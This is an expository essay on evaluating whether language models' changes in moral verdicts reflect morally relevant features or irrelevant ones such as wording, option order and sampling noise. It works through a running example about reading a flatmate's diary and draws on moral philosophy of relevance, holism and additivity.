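# Morally relevant and irrelevant features as causes of changed verdicts in language models

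## The two-part test for a change of moral verdict

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and produces a likely continuation. Its developers have trained it further so that the continuation reads like a helpful assistant's reply. People ask these models moral questions, and researchers do so to learn what the answers depend on. A model's *verdict* is its answer to whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, or to which option someone should choose.

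A language model can condemn an act in one version of a story and excuse it in the next, or drop its first answer after a few rounds of argument. Sometimes a sensible adviser would also change the verdict, because the second version contains a fact that matters, but sometimes only the order of two answer options has changed. The two-part test is a proposal for distinguishing legitimate changes from glitches. Under this test, the verdict should stay the same when only wording, framing or order changes, and it should change when something morally relevant changes.

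In one example, Dana shares a flat with another student. One evening, while the flatmate is out, Dana takes the flatmate's diary from a drawer and reads it without asking. Was that wrong?

### Getting a verdict out of a model

An experimenter can judge a model's moral opinion only from the text it produces, and so has to decide what kind of text to ask for.

Forced choice is the easiest way to elicit a verdict. The prompt about Dana ends with a list of permitted answers ("yes" or "no", "A" or "B"), and the experimenter records which one the model outputs. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the verdict from the answer word and that word's position in the prompt. A "yes" to "Is it wrong?" may reflect a condemnation of Dana, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards whichever option the prompt listed first, and one question isn't enough to tell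 which.

The answer options offered to a model also affect its verdict. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to two-way dilemmas. Most of the fifteen models, and the human participants, then chose the compromise more often than any other option. So a model that answers "wrong" about Dana might have answered "it depends why she did it" if it had been given that option.

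A rating recovers some of that shading. Huang asked models to rate the acceptability of an act and, in a separate request, of its alternative, converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted:

$$\theta = a_{\text{act}} - a_{\text{alternative}}$$

If a model rates reading the diary 2 out of 10 and leaving it shut 9 out of 10, then θ is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the first rating rises to 4 when Dana has a better reason, θ rises to −0.5, a change that a yes/no question might not show.

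In the remaining method, free text, the model replies as it would to anyone asking for advice, and a second model, the *judge*, converts the reply into a label or a number. This is closest to how people use these systems, but the results also depend on how the judge reads the replies. In Huang's study, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a judge placed each reply on a nine-point scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". It matched human raters exactly 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time.

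Blame is harder to classify than a choice between two actions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) sorted models' free-form advice on personal quarrels from a Reddit forum by whether it faulted the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. Their two human annotators agreed on only 66% of replies, but on 89% when the question was just whether the advice implicated the narrator. Huang's judges only had to identify which of two actions a reply chose, which probably explains most of the gap in agreement between the two studies.

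### Why the same question can get two answers

Ask a model about Dana twice, in identical words, and the verdicts may differ. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. This is *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance there is in the draw. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

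$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "wrong" with a score of 2 and "acceptable" with a score of 1. It returns "wrong" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the answer with the highest score, so the answer should be "wrong" every time.

In practice, a model's answers can vary somewhat even at temperature 0. Computers round when they add long decimals, so the order of addition can change the last digit of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this can affect an answer. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the shape of the batch determines the order of addition. When the two top scores are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse them, so the same prompt can get a different answer depending on what other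 requests the server is handling.

Numerical variation and sampling both make repeated runs disagree mostly on close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical variation and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Sampling follows the same pattern because a verdict with a 99% probability is drawn in almost every run, while one with a probability near 50% often changes between runs.

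A model's *noise floor* is how often it disagrees with itself on the identical question, and researchers need to know it to interpret changed verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, three times each. The yes/no verdict varied on between 0 and 7 of the 100, depending on the model and its settings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found self-disagreement of 4–13% in an older group (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B). Their higher figure may reflect the task rather than the models, since the older models chose among more categories and judged real quarrels, while Madur's set included many textbook dilemmas. If 6% of verdicts flip when the diary goes from blue to red, in a model that flips 6% of the time anyway, the flips are no evidence that the colour had an effect.

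### The reasoning trace

Many current models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Users of earlier models could get something similar by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes that practice from newer systems whose developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the trace a regular stage before the answer. The model samples the trace token by token, and the verdict depends on the trace as well as on the case. If the model happens to sample "privacy" rather than "concern" early in the trace, the rest of its reasoning can change.

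Providers often let users switch the reasoning trace on or off, and Madur used this option to compare each model's verdicts with and without the trace. The majority verdict from three runs in each condition differed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and on 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. However, the amount of reasoning varied greatly between models, with Claude using an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen 2,639.

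A trace may not show why the model reached its verdict. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace *faithful* only if it reflects the information the model relied on, and proposes testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If a trace about Dana justifies the verdict with the line "the flatmate never gave permission", an experimenter can reverse that line and let the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the line.

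### Two versions of a case, and one conversation

"The model changed its verdict" can describe two different events. In one, an experimenter gives a model two versions of Dana's case in separate sessions, neither with access to the other, and gets different verdicts. The change exists only in the experimenter's comparison, since nothing inside the model went from one view to another.

In the other, the model gives a different verdict after a later message in the same conversation, with its first verdict now part of the text it is continuing. This is a *revision*, and it can be proper because the user may supply new facts later. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee, which one ought to keep until one learns on the way that one's child has had a medical emergency. Moral conclusions are *defeasible*, meaning that they can be sound given what was known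 and still be overturned by what is learned later. If the user mentions in a third message that Dana's flatmate had talked of ending her life, a model that repeats its first answer unaltered has missed a relevant fact. If the third message is only "Are you sure?", the model has no new fact to respond to. A model can also revise its verdict partway through a reasoning trace. Unless it can look things up, it receives no new information during the trace, so whatever changed the verdict was there at the start.

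Experimenters can also compare paired conversations. Tennant and colleagues gave models the same two arguments, one for an act and one against it, either together in one message or split across two, and compared how the conversations ended.

### The test in plain words

A feature of a case, or of its presentation, is *morally relevant* if it counts for or against the act or changes how much something else counts. What makes a feature relevant is a separate question. The test has two parts. *Invariance* requires the verdict to stay the same when two versions of a case differ only in irrelevant features. *Sensitivity* requires the verdict, or the confidence behind it, to shift in the right direction when the versions differ in a relevant feature.

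| What changes | First version | Second version | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | The diary is blue | The diary is red | Stay put |
| Option order | "Wrong" comes first | "Acceptable" comes first | Stay put |
| Question | "Is it wrong?" | "Is it acceptable?" | Stay put, so "yes" becomes "no" |
| Stakes | No sign of danger | Dana suspects a suicide risk | Move towards acceptable |
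| Consent | No permission | The flatmate has said Dana may read it | Move towards acceptable |
| Intent | Dana reads it to help | Dana reads it to mock | Move towards wrong |

A model can be sensitive to a feature without reversing its verdict. Permission should probably reverse the verdict, but a suspicion of suicide might only move a cautious model to "wrong, but understandable", which still counts as a change. If $w$ is the probability that the model returns "wrong", estimated over repeated runs, then $w$ must be equal in both versions for the first three rows, up to noise. It must fall for the next two rows and rise for the last.

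Meeting only one of the two demands shows little. A model that returns the verdict "wrong" for every case is perfectly invariant, since its verdict stays the same when the diary's colour or the order of the options changes, but it also stays the same when the flatmate has said yes. (A model that always outputs the *word* "yes" is a different case, and it fails the third row.) A model that reacts to everything is perfectly sensitive. Its verdict softens when there is permission or danger, but also when the diary is red.

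Image classifiers showed both failures years earlier. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that classifiers were too sensitive to changes that didn't matter and too insensitive to changes that did. They could replace almost all of a picture's visible content without changing the classifier's output at all. Reducing one fault can worsen the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), defences that made classifiers of handwritten digits ignore tiny alterations also made them ignore alterations that turned one digit into another. These were small image models, so the results can't tell us how language models reach moral verdicts, but they are a reason to worry when a developer trains a model for stable verdicts and measures only stability.

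Jacobsen and colleagues could give precise definitions of both faults because they assumed an *oracle*, such as a person who looks at the picture and knows what it shows. People rarely disagree about whether a digit is a 3, but they do disagree about what matters morally.

### Where the test comes from

Software testers have long had to check programs whose correct output they don't know. One method is *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relation between two outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that the program returns the same value for 143°.

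Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this to language software with a method called CheckList. An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, and a *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Their examples included programs that label airline tweets as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another shouldn't affect the label, but Google's commercial service failed that test 20.8% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" shouldn't make the service score a tweet as more positive, but it did 34.6% of the time. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that such tests can expose weaknesses that accuracy scores miss.

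In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test items that changed the right answer. For example, changing "two" to "three" in a true caption about two chow dogs made it false of its pictures. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues cautioned that passing such a test confirms little, because no one can test every nearby case, although a failure does show that the model has the boundary between answers in the wrong place.

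Directional tests suit ethics much better than contrast sets because they require only the direction in which the verdict should change, not a known right answer. Two people who disagree about whether Dana acted wrongly can still agree that the flatmate's permission would make the act less wrong.

The most prominent statement of the moral version of the idea is *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues. The paper criticises the habit of crediting models with moral expertise because people like, or agree with, their answers. UAB Reporter (2026), a news outlet of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, describes the paper's central distinction. Moral *performance* is producing appropriate outputs, while moral *competence* is producing them on the basis of morally relevant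 considerations.

Matching human verdicts measures only performance, because a good copy of moral reasoning can yield the same verdicts as the real thing. The paper calls this the *facsimile problem*. Training text includes the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, and presumably plenty of advice about diaries. A model that returns "wrong" for Dana may have weighed the flatmate's privacy, or it may have reproduced the usual answer to a familiar question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also worry that existing evaluations may not assess moral reasoning adequately.

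Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on fresh cases they are unlikely to have seen, presenting the same scenarios in varied wordings and formats, and substituting a range of relevant and irrelevant details into each question. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that relies on a stock answer about lying may not get both comparisons right. Norms also vary between domains and cultures, a challenge that Haas and colleagues name and that, according to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve. In a household where everyone reads everyone's letters, the detail "without asking" may matter less than it does in Dana's flat.

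## What makes a feature morally relevant

To apply the two-part test to Dana, an experimenter must decide in advance that the diary's colour is irrelevant and the flatmate's permission is relevant. Almost everyone would agree with both decisions, but it is harder to say what makes them correct. Supervenience and universalizability, two well-known consistency principles in ethics, do not settle the question, though they seem as if they should.

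### Two principles that leave the question open

*Supervenience* is the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Now imagine a second embezzlement with the same sum, the same method, the same trust on the customers' side and the same consequences. It seems impossible that the second one should be right. If $B(a)$ is the full list of an act's non-moral properties and $M(a)$ is its moral status, then for any two possible acts $a$ and $b$

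$$B(a) = B(b) \;\Rightarrow\; M(a) = M(b)$$

Philosophers disagree about which properties belong in $B$. A weaker version of the supervenience thesis applies only to acts within the same possible world, so it would allow rightness to go with maximising happiness in one world and with obeying Kant's categorical imperative in another. Experimenters need the stronger version because they compare imaginary cases.

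A related principle about judgements is that it is a mistake to treat two situations as morally different while believing them identical in every other respect. This is enough to fault some changes of verdict. A model that returns "wrong" for Dana on one run and "acceptable" on the next has treated the same situation in two ways. So has a model whose verdict changes when two answer options swap positions, because their order isn't part of what Dana did. But supervenience doesn't constrain the verdicts on two cases that differ in even one property, so someone can condemn reading red diaries and excuse reading blue ones without violating it.

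Supervenience describes how moral status varies with an act's other features, but it doesn't explain why. In principle, one could write a table that pairs a complete description of every possible act with its moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on both sides of the debate over moral principles generally agree that such a table would not amount to a set of principles. It would contain a great deal of irrelevant information and would not explain why any act has the moral status it does.

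*Universalizability* is the requirement that a person who makes a moral judgement accept the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, whoever is involved. The philosopher R. M. Hare made it the centre of his moral theory. If Dana thinks she may read her flatmate's diary, she has to accept that her flatmate may read hers in the same circumstances. This rules out special pleading, but it doesn't rule out treating a diary's colour as morally relevant, because a person could consistently apply the rule "reading red diaries is wrong" to everyone. Applying the requirement therefore depends on already knowing which similarities are relevant.

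### Counting for an act and settling the verdict

The earlier definition of relevance has to be tied to a particular case. A feature is relevant in a case if it is a reason for or against the act, or if it changes whether another feature is such a reason or how strong that reason is.

The second half of the definition covers several roles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism illustrates with a funny remark. The remark's humour is some reason to make it. An appreciative audience is an *enabler*, because without one the humour would be no reason at all. If the remark would also be offensive, the offence may be a *defeater*, which stops the humour from counting, whereas a reason that is merely outweighed still counts. A mood that is too sombre is an *intensifier*, because it makes the humour a stronger reason, and an *attenuator* would make it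 a weaker one.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, a leading moral particularist, rejects a simpler definition, on which a feature is relevant if it would decide the issue were it the only relevant one. Any feature meets that condition, including the colour of the diary. Dropping the word "relevant" makes the definition worse, because no act has only one feature. Dancy compares considering a feature alone to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

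On the definition given here, a feature can be relevant without changing the overall verdict. Dancy separates *absolute* principles, on which every act of a certain type is wrong overall, from *contributory* ones, on which the feature only counts against the act. A broken promise can make an act worse even if the act's kindness makes it right overall. W. D. Ross set out the classic contributory theory in 1930. It lists duties (to keep promises, to be just, not to cause harm) that can conflict and outweigh one another.

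Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intrusion on the flatmate's privacy counts 6 against reading her diary and Dana's worry about her counts 2 in favour, for a balance of −4. If the flatmate once read Dana's diary, that might count 1 in favour and bring the balance to −3. The new fact is relevant, but the act is still wrong. The same fact would reverse the verdict in a case that starts at −0.5. So whether a verdict flips depends on both how much the feature matters and how close the case was to begin with.

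### Three ways a detail can bear on a verdict

A detail can matter in itself, as the flatmate's suffering would, or only because of something else it indicates or causes. A reader can also take the fact that somebody *mentioned* it as a hint.

The hint depends on a convention that the philosopher Paul Grice made one of his maxims of cooperative talk. Speakers normally mention what is relevant, so listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this convention affects the short moral stories that researchers give to models. The writers of these stories usually leave out irrelevant details, choose loaded verbs such as "steal" and end with a pointed question, so a reader can assume that anything left in the story is there for a reason.

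Weather is a standard example of a detail that doesn't matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's instructions for making trivial variations on a dilemma suggested changing sunny weather to rainy, along with décor, the time of day and minor hobbies. This seems right in Dana's case, since rain is no reason for or against opening a drawer. But if a father leaves a toddler in the garden for an hour, rain matters a great deal, because the child will get cold and wet. Even then, rain doesn't matter in itself, since it would make no difference if the child were warm and dry under a roof. A mention of rain might also work as a hint. If the story about Dana includes "It had started to rain", a reader may guess that the flatmate was about to come home early and that Dana knew it.

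The roof in the toddler example suggests a general way to find out whether a detail matters in itself, which is to vary the detail while holding fixed whatever it might indicate or cause.

Physical distance is a harder case. A person ten metres from a drowning child seems to have a stronger duty to help than a person ten kilometres away. But someone nearby can usually see what is happening, arrive in time and tell whether anyone else is going to help. These things all matter, and distance is a good guide to them. Suppose the person ten kilometres away is piloting a rescue drone over the water, with a clear view and as good a chance of saving the child as the bystander has. If the pilot's duty is just as strong, distance mattered only as a proxy. Some people think the duty is just as strong, while others think nearness also matters in itself. The method can identify this disagreement but can't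 settle it. Distance can also be a hint. For example, a reader who learns that Dana's flatmate is abroad may infer that Dana expected never to be caught.

In the last example, an engineer on a cargo ship discovers that the captain has been dumping oily waste and falsifying the log, and she asks a model whether she ought to report it. In a second version of her message, she adds that she will have no internet access for three weeks after sending it. This affects what she should do, though not whether the captain acted wrongly, because nobody can have a duty to file an online report tonight without a connection. In the vocabulary above, an enabler is missing. Her reason to use the reporting website lapses for now, but she still has a reason to make sure somebody learns of the dumping. A model responds well if it changes its advice from "report it tonight" to "copy the log and report it in port",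 but probably not if it changes it to "you needn't report it".

The missing connection is also evidence that she can't call for help, in which case she depends on the captain for her safety and retaliation would be more dangerous. A reader may also take the remark as a hint that she wants a way to report offline or that she is looking for an excuse.

Added details can act as hints, which complicates the invariance half of the test. When an experimenter adds a sentence about the weather and the verdict shifts, the model may have treated the sentence as relevant because it was included, as a cooperative listener would. Replacing "sunny" with "rainy" is a somewhat fairer comparison because both versions mention the weather.

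### When features interact

Philosophers often try to isolate a feature by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels published a famous pair in 1975, in an article on euthanasia. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones stands by and watches him drown. The motive and the outcome are the same, but Smith kills the child, while Jones lets the child die. Most readers think Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

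In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. This step is valid only under *additivity*, the assumption that each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral total, whatever else is true of the case. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces doubts about this assumption to G. E. Moore, who held in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife and fork are very useful together, but either alone is of limited use.

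A small calculation shows how much depends on the assumption. Let $m$ be 1 if the agent has a murderous motive and 0 otherwise, and let $k$ be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die. If badness is additive, it has the form

$$\text{badness} = 10m + wk$$

and since Smith and Jones are equally bad, $w$ must be 0. Killing is then no worse than letting die in any case at all. But suppose that the formula is

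$$\text{badness} = 10m + 6k - 6mk$$

Smith and Jones both score 10, as before, but where nobody has a murderous motive, killing scores 6 and letting die scores 0. Perhaps a motive as vile as theirs makes both acts so bad that the usual difference disappears. The numbers are made up and don't show that killing is worse than letting die, but they do show that comparing Smith with Jones can't rule that out. Like Rachels, an experimenter who finds that a feature makes no difference in one pair of cases has learned about that feature in only one context.

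Dancy's *holism* goes further, holding that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, and may even be a reason against it in a third. He starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action can vary too. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that should not exist. Dancy sees no grounds for expecting moral reasons to work differently.

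The flatmate's permission varies in the same way. The second and third columns of the table below differ only in whether she has said "You can read it".

| Situation | She has said nothing | She has said "You can read it" | Effect of her words |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening, with no pressure on her | Wrong | Acceptable | They remove the privacy objection |
| Dana has threatened to have her evicted unless she agrees | Wrong | Wrong | None, because she had no real choice |
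| She has already published the diary as a book | Acceptable | Acceptable | None, because there was no objection left to remove |
| She is drunk, and last week she made Dana promise to refuse if she ever offered it while drunk | Wrong | Wrong, and now also a broken promise | They give Dana a further reason not to read it |

On the ordinary evening, permission defeats the objection to reading the diary. Even then, it isn't a reason *for* reading it, since nobody ought to read a diary just because its owner allows it. In the second row, coercion prevents permission from defeating the objection.

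### Default reasons and longer descriptions

If features can change their role this freely, even the colour of the diary could matter, for instance if the flatmate kept her private thoughts in a red diary and her recipes in a blue one. Holists still want to explain why permission deserves attention in a way that colour does not.

Dancy answers that some features are *default* reasons. Pain, for example, needs no further explanation when it is bad, only when it isn't. Colour matters only if something special about the case makes it matter. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly propose that "lying is wrong" is true under normal conditions, much as "tigers have stripes" is true even though a few tigers have none. In a game of bluffing, conditions aren't normal, so the objection to lying doesn't apply.

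*Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are implausible or don't give holists what they need. An experimenter probably needs only a modest version of the distinction, which treats a default as a sensible first guess. For example, permission usually matters, so the experimenter should include it and then check that nothing in the story cancels it.

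Opponents of holism have a different reply. They say that examples like the coerced permission describe the feature too loosely. On their view, the feature that removes the objection is *freely given* permission, which is absent from the second row of the table. They can also require that she was sober, which handles the drunken offer, and that she has not since withdrawn her permission. With enough conditions, the feature may always count in the same way.

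Dancy objects in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the long description is no longer a reason. My having promised is a reason to act, but the fact that nobody forced me to promise only enables the promise to count as a reason. The complete description guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in it. Another worry is that such large bundles of facts will seldom occur twice, which makes it hard to say that two people acted for the same reason.

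Some generalists (defenders of moral principles) accept that everyday reasons vary but look for more basic reasons that don't. For example, the reason to take a particular train today depends on whether one promised to, but keeping a promise might always count in an act's favour. For Roger Crisp, the constant reasons are virtues, so an act's being honest, just or generous always counts in its favour. Dancy doubts this, because wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate but no better for that. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity and Holton (2002) discuss an intermediate view called weak particularism, on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

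Holism also doesn't imply that there are no rules. There could be a finite list of reasons and a finite list of things that defeat or enable them, all working in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism gives Kant as a possible example. On one reading, he held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. Selim Berker argues that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, as some particularists think, it is unclear what they mean when they say that a feature "counts in favour" of an act.

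### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that even reasons of constant weight and direction can combine in ways that addition can't represent. This challenges the view that the most basic reasons add up, which one could still hold after accepting the points above about everyday features.

In the model that Keeling attacks, each factor $x_i$ is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and it has a weight $w_i$. An act is permissible if the weighted sum $\sum w_i x_i$ is high enough, but we have to choose whether it must exceed zero or can equal zero. Neither choice fits both of the following cases. In the first, the flatmate and her sister wrote the diary together, so Dana may read it only if *both* agree. In the second, the flatmate is the only author, and Dana may read it if *either* the flatmate agrees or her life is in danger. With two factors of weight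 1, the sum is 2 if both are present, 0 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. A sum of zero must therefore make reading the diary impermissible in the first case and permissible in the second.

| Factors present | Sum | Permissible if the sum must exceed 0 | Permissible if 0 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only one | 0 | No | Yes |
| Neither | −2 | No | No |

The stricter threshold gives the right answers for the shared diary, and the looser one gives the right answers for permission or danger. No choice of weights makes a single threshold work for both. For the stricter threshold to permit reading when only one factor is present, $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_2 - w_1$ would both have to be greater than zero. For the looser threshold to forbid it, both would have to be less than zero. Neither is possible, because the two differences add up to zero.

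An additivist could use one threshold for some cases and the other for the rest, but would need to explain what determines which threshold applies. Saying that a case needs both factors doesn't explain this, because the model was supposed to determine whether both are needed. Keeling describes a witness who saw certain people enter a bank. If the lawyer asks whether she saw Defendants 1 *and* 2, she may say yes only if she saw both. If the lawyer asks about 1 *or* 2, one is enough. The features are the two sightings in both cases, so ranking them can't determine which threshold applies.

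Additivists can reply that the sightings are only *derivative* reasons to say yes, and that the ultimate reason is that saying yes would be honest. Keeling admits that nobody can rule this out without an agreed list of ultimate reasons, and offers another pair of cases in which the two factors are honesty and justice.

The dilemma also depends on the assumption that everything else in the case is evenly balanced. Keeling acknowledges that one can avoid the dilemma by giving absent factors a value of 0 and adding a constant to the sum, but objects that the constant corresponds to nothing in our deliberation. In Dana's case, the constant seems to correspond to the standing objection to reading other people's diaries. If that objection is worth −3, two permissions worth 2 each outweigh it only together, while either permission or danger, worth 4 each, outweighs it alone. So additivity can account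 for these two diary cases. The coerced permission is a more serious problem, because additivity requires each feature's weight to be independent of the others, and here coercion changes the weight of permission. The additivist would have to say that permission was never an ultimate reason, and that what matters is respect for the flatmate's free choice.

### Relevance case by case

Whether holists or their opponents are right, someone building a test has to read the whole case, so listing "permission" as a relevant feature isn't enough. If holism is true, the tester has to check whether permission counts in that case. If it is false, and the constant feature is "permission, freely given, while sober, and not withdrawn", the tester has to check whether all the conditions hold.

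Other cases are still useful. Dancy allows that if a feature mattered in one case, it may well matter in the next, and that one should check whether it does. He rejects the inference that it *must*. All parties agree that when two cases deserve different verdicts, they must differ in some relevant way. A generalist may ask for a principle that separates them, while a particularist may be satisfied with a reason that applies only here.

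Researchers have no general method for finding the morally relevant features of a new situation, which *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) calls the feature problem. An evaluation can therefore cover only the features that its designers thought of.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had to decide which details were morally irrelevant when they used GPT-5.4 to add distractions to 1,000 moral stories. For a milder version, they accepted a rewritten story only if its ratio of moral to non-moral language, scored with a dictionary of over 3,000 words, had fallen. For a harder version, they asked for details that might matter morally in other circumstances but did not matter in the story at hand. Two experts then checked a sample, and by the time they had read 30 stories they agreed almost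 completely that the additions were irrelevant. This check was necessary because a score based on vocabulary can't show whether a detail matters in a particular story. For example, "You can read it" would get the same score whether or not Dana had threatened her flatmate with eviction.

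## The argument that the test identifies legitimate changes

After an experimenter has read Dana's case closely and listed the features that matter in it, we still need an argument for why a change of verdict that passes the two-part test should count as legitimate, meaning that it is a response to reasons. The argument has four premises.

1. Cases that are alike in every morally relevant feature deserve the same verdict.
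2. If a model's verdicts on two such cases differ, something morally irrelevant produced the difference.
3. A change that something irrelevant produced is not a response to reasons.
4. A change that follows a relevant feature, and would not have occurred without it, is a response to reasons.

Premises 1 to 3 support the demand for invariance, and premise 4 supports the demand for sensitivity.

Premise 1 is the safest. If two cases deserve different verdicts, then by supervenience they differ in some way, and whatever accounts for the different verdicts is relevant by definition. The premise does require counting whatever an added detail properly suggests as part of the case.

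### Dilemmas with more than one defensible answer

Suppose Dana has read the diary, found nothing alarming and put it back. Should she tell her flatmate? Honesty is a reason to tell her, but the news would hurt her and might end the friendship. If both answers are defensible, a model that advises Dana to confess in one session and to stay silent in the next may have made no mistake either time.

Tennant and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. They still argue that reaching conflicting conclusions about the same dilemma shows flawed reasoning, just as answering 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 3 = 5 would show flawed arithmetic. The comparison is imperfect because one of those sums must be wrong, while "tell her" and "keep quiet" might both be acceptable advice.

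One reply is to compare graded judgements instead of single answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the model advises confession. If $p$ is 0.5 however the experimenter orders the arguments, two runs will disagree half the time, but the order has no effect. If $p$ is 0.9 when the argument for confessing comes last and 0.1 when it comes first, the order has a large effect, and the fact that both answers are defensible doesn't explain it. Dana may choose either of two good options, but the order in which she heard about them is no reason to prefer one.

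When $p$ stays at 0.5, the random draw produces each difference between runs. A random draw isn't a moral reason either, so premise 2 still holds. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that variation from sampling is choice at all. In a real tie, the random draw does no harm, because Dana could just as well toss a coin.

The harm comes from how the model words its answer. If one user gets the answer "you must confess" and another gets "you must not", both pieces of advice are defensible, but the case doesn't support the "must". A better answer to both users would be that the decision is close. If users with one kind of name get advice to confess and users with another kind get advice to stay silent, the model also treats them differently for no good reason, even though nobody got bad advice.

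### Irrelevant causes that draw attention to relevant features

People's moral judgements depend on irrelevant things too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups read hypothetical scenarios. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. Some philosophers infer from such results that intuitive moral judgements are unreliable.

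Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that the principle behind this inference is ambiguous. On one reading, people are clearly sensitive to order, but the principle that they shouldn't be is false. On the other, the evidence that people are sensitive to order is weak, and the principle would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception. Someone who reads about a coerced permission before reading about Dana might learn from the first story to notice something in Dana's that they would otherwise have missed.

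So premise 3 is too simple. The message "Are you sure?" has no moral content, but it could cause a model to consider a sentence in the story that it ignored in its first answer. If that sentence then changes the verdict, the change is a response to reasons, even though a morally irrelevant message triggered it. An experimenter can check this by deleting the sentence from the story and sending "Are you sure?" again. If the verdict still changes, the sentence probably didn't cause the original change.

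### What responding to reasons involves

Work on moral responsibility includes a developed theory of responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) hold that people have the control that responsibility requires when they act from their own "reasons-responsive mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether a mechanism is responsive, one holds it fixed and considers what it would produce if the reasons were different. The sensitivity half of the two-part test examines verdicts in much the same way.

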